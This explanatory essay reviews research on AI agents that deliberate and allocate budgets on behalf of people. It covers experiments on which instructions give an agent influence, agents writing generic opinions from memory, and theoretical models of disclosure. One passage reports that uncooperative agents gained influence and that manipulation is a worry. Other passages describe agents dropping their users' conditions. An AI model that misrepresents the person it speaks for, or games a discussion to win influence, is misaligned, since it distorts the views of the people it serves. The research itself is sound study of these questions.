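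The direct discussion was also unusual because it put one human among four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up. The experiment therefore compared talking to AI agents with having an agent talk to other agents on the participant's behalf, and neither is much like a discussion among humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a human discussion, which they had not tried.

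These ratings measure participants' experience, not how much of anyone's view reached the budget. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but Anthis and colleagues found that those judgments explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. People seem to have wanted something besides accuracy. One participant complained of having "no agency", and another felt that the agent "was steamrolled".

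Taking part also changed what people wanted. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they discussed them directly and 13.9 points when agents spoke for them. The difference is small, but it suggests a limit on any delegate who works from an earlier interview. Even a perfect record of a resident's views may misrepresent her once she has heard the other side.

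### Instructions and influence

To find out what gives an agent influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing fictional people, whom a language model also played. They randomly varied the instructions that each fictional person gave to their agent. They then measured how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. If the person wants shares p₁ to p₄ and the group adopts g₁ to g₄, the similarity is

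100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

For example, if someone wants to split money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four options and each gets 25 per cent, the similarity is 80, because 20 per cent of the money went to different options than the person wanted.

Agents had more influence if they spoke later in the discussion, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state the person's preferred percentages. Whether an agent argued logically or emotionally made no significant difference. The table shows roughly how large the effects were in a second experiment, with 6,000 discussions among agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models. Its first two figures apply the measured effect to the full range of instructions.

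| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative setting instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

None of these effects is large on its own, but if they add up, the three instructions together bring the budget nearly 9 points closer to what a person wants. Having an agent in the discussion at all brought it only 6.2 points closer than having none. So a resident could gain more from knowing how to instruct her agent than the average resident gains from having one.

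So two residents with identical values can shift the budget by different amounts, which goes against the equal treatment behind May's anonymity condition. The underlying model also matters. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models. A town that let residents bring their own agents might therefore give more say to residents who could pay for a better one.

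Agents that exaggerated their clients' numbers did worse in the main experiment than agents that reported them accurately, and no better in the second. But uncooperative agents did gain influence, and participants who had them liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion. As more people learned to tell their agents to be uncooperative, the advantage would probably shrink, and those who hadn't learned would lose out. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but nobody has tested whether this would help.

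### Why the agents stopped writing policies

Anthis and colleagues began with a more open format. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents for fictional people drafted three to ten rules for governing "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The fictional people were very easy to please, rating how well their own group's policy represented them at an average of 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

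In 90 per cent of cases, the fictional person found the rule they most wanted somewhere in their group's policy, but 69 per cent also found it in the policy of an unrelated group. The first figure therefore overstates how well the groups represented their own members, because the policies were much alike. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action, while only 35 protected an agent from punishment for reporting a problem.

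The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where the four shares had to add up to 100 per cent, and disagreement appeared. In the Gemini experiment the average similarity was about 75, so about a quarter of the money went somewhere other than where the person wanted it.

A written policy can satisfy two people by including a sentence for each, much as the public's list of principles for a chatbot favoured both the common good and individual autonomy. In a budget, giving one priority more leaves less for the others, so a restrictive format can reveal a conflict that open wording hides. Everyone might endorse a paragraph about "a riverbank that serves the whole community" but agree on little when the council asks them to divide the money.

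The simulation may have produced some of the harmony, since language models tend to be agreeable and real residents might have objected to rules that the fictional ones accepted. The budget could also have created some of the conflict. On one topic, people had to divide money between requiring companies to get permission before using personal data and restricting government surveillance, though a country could do both. It is also unclear what giving 30 per cent to a permission requirement would mean. Someone who thinks that companies must never use her data without consent can only express that in the budget by asking for a larger share. Budgets bring out conflicts over priorities, but the reasons and prohibitions have to come from the interview.

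### Agents that speak from memory

Interviewing every resident about every issue would take up much of the time that agents are supposed to save. On Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users, agents can skip the interview. Each agent keeps notes from past conversations and can join new discussions by itself, using the notes to write an opinion for its user. If a user directs the agent to a particular discussion, it interviews them on the topic first.

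*Habermolt* uses text embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within a discussion are. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words, although almost all of those agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions from agents that people ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, and longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

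The comparison uses only 33 opinions from interviews, and embeddings reflect wording as well as opinion. Some agents may have expressed different views in the same style. Still, the most likely explanation is that an agent with no specific information writes what its model would have written for anybody. Eli's agent might have information showing that he distrusts big projects and cares about his neighbours, but nothing showing that he would accept the dam if the town rehoused them.

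The site lets users correct such mistakes by editing anything their agents write, and it emails them each week about an action that may need checking. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. A correction usually updates the agent's notes, but it doesn't change what the agent has already said in similar discussions. An agent that submits many opinions can therefore leave its user with more to correct than she would have had to write herself.

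The site, which combines opinions into one statement, has the same problem with agreeable prose. The statements that the most agents recognised as their own tended to be generic. Statements that specified who should act, how and by when were more useful to a policymaker but lost support.

### How much should people tell an agent?

People may also have good reasons not to tell their agents everything. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who must agree on a single number. Both have agents, and each decides only how much to tell theirs. If a person wants θ and the model assumes that people in general want μ, her agent is expected to ask for

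λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The group adopts the average of what the two agents ask for. Each person wants to keep down the sum of two things, the squared distance between the result and her own wish, and the cost of informing her agent.

Suppose two residents are choosing the size of a park, and the model assumes that people want 10 hectares. One resident wants 13 and the other wants 10.5. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their numerical examples, the first resident reveals enough to bring λ to about 0.81, so her agent submits 12.4 hectares. The second tells his agent nothing, so it submits 10. The resulting park is 11.2 hectares, whereas it would have been 11.75 if both had spoken for themselves.

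An agent that fills gaps with typical opinions favours people whose opinions are typical. The second resident therefore ends up closer to his wish than if he had taken part directly, even though he did no work, while the first ends up further away despite doing a lot of work.

Chen and colleagues prove that agents never bring the group closer to its members' wishes overall than direct participation would. Agents can still be better on balance if taking part directly is burdensome enough. In the example, that burden must exceed about 1.1 units per resident, on the scale that measures squared hectares. Chen and colleagues also predict that people reveal more when their wishes lie on opposite sides of the model's assumption, because each has to counteract the other. People on the same side are tempted to leave the explaining to someone else.

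Nobody in this model reveals everything, because it assumes that complete disclosure would be infinitely costly. That assumption seems about right for a person's values in general, but not for a question about the size of a park. A single number also can't express conditions or prohibitions, so the model covers only one way an agent can lose detail.

### Same words or same outcome?

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) say that an agent represents a person well if replacing her with it leads to outcomes that are equally good for the participants on average. They argue that the agent needn't reproduce her words. Requiring identical words is too strict, because a different style may make no difference to the decision, but it can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow as a discussion continues.

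Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 2,290 British participants in the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained language models to write the participants' critiques and had the machine revise its drafts using these instead of the real ones. Another model estimated how far each participant would agree with the results. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all, even when the trained models replaced everyone in the group. Models without this training did clearly worse.

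In one example, a participant agreed with a mandatory wealth tax, as long as it was not so severe that rich people took their money abroad. The smaller trained model's response expressed agreement with the draft and described it as capturing the nuances well, but left out the condition. The larger model's response expressed agreement and repeated the condition. Both models are tiny by current standards, so a modern agent would probably keep a condition its client had stated so plainly.

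The definition can miss lost detail. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen critique, the group's statement stayed fairly similar whichever model wrote the replacement. They think the machine ignores critiques that differ greatly from the rest. If so, the agent of someone with unusual views could write almost anything without affecting the outcome. Bo's agent might leave out the graves entirely and still pass the test, because the machine would have ignored Bo's own critique too.

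### A direct test of lost detail

None of these studies followed one person's conditions and prohibitions from what she said to what the group decided. Researchers could do this by first asking residents to write down their values about an issue, including what they would never accept, what their support depends on, and which options they can't compare. Agents would then interview the residents and take part in a discussion. Readers who didn't know the purpose of the study could check which of the written values came up in the interview, which the agent mentioned in the discussion, and which affected the decision. This would show where a value was lost and therefore what to fix. If the agent never asked about graves, the interview needs to be improved. If it learned about them but didn't mention them, it needs longer messages or different instructions.

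The researchers could also put new cases to each resident and her agent separately. Would Bo accept moving the graves if the descendants asked for it? Would the riverside families accept a smaller dam that harmed the fish? Agreement between resident and agent would mean little by itself, since a model can guess many answers without knowing anything about the person. The agent should do better than a model given only her age and politics, and better than another resident's agent. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the agent can't be expected to match her perfectly. Asking her the same questions again a few weeks later would show how much agreement is possible.

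Another check would be to change one detail in an interview, such as replacing "never" with "only if the families agree", and run the discussion many times with each version. If the agent's messages were the same for both versions, the agent would be treating two different values alike, just as a ballot records both with the same cross.

Researchers would have to give Farah the same test to find out whether personal agents keep more detail than shared delegates like her. She speaks for many families and can't remember everything they told her, but they may be more likely to answer her phone calls than to open a weekly email.
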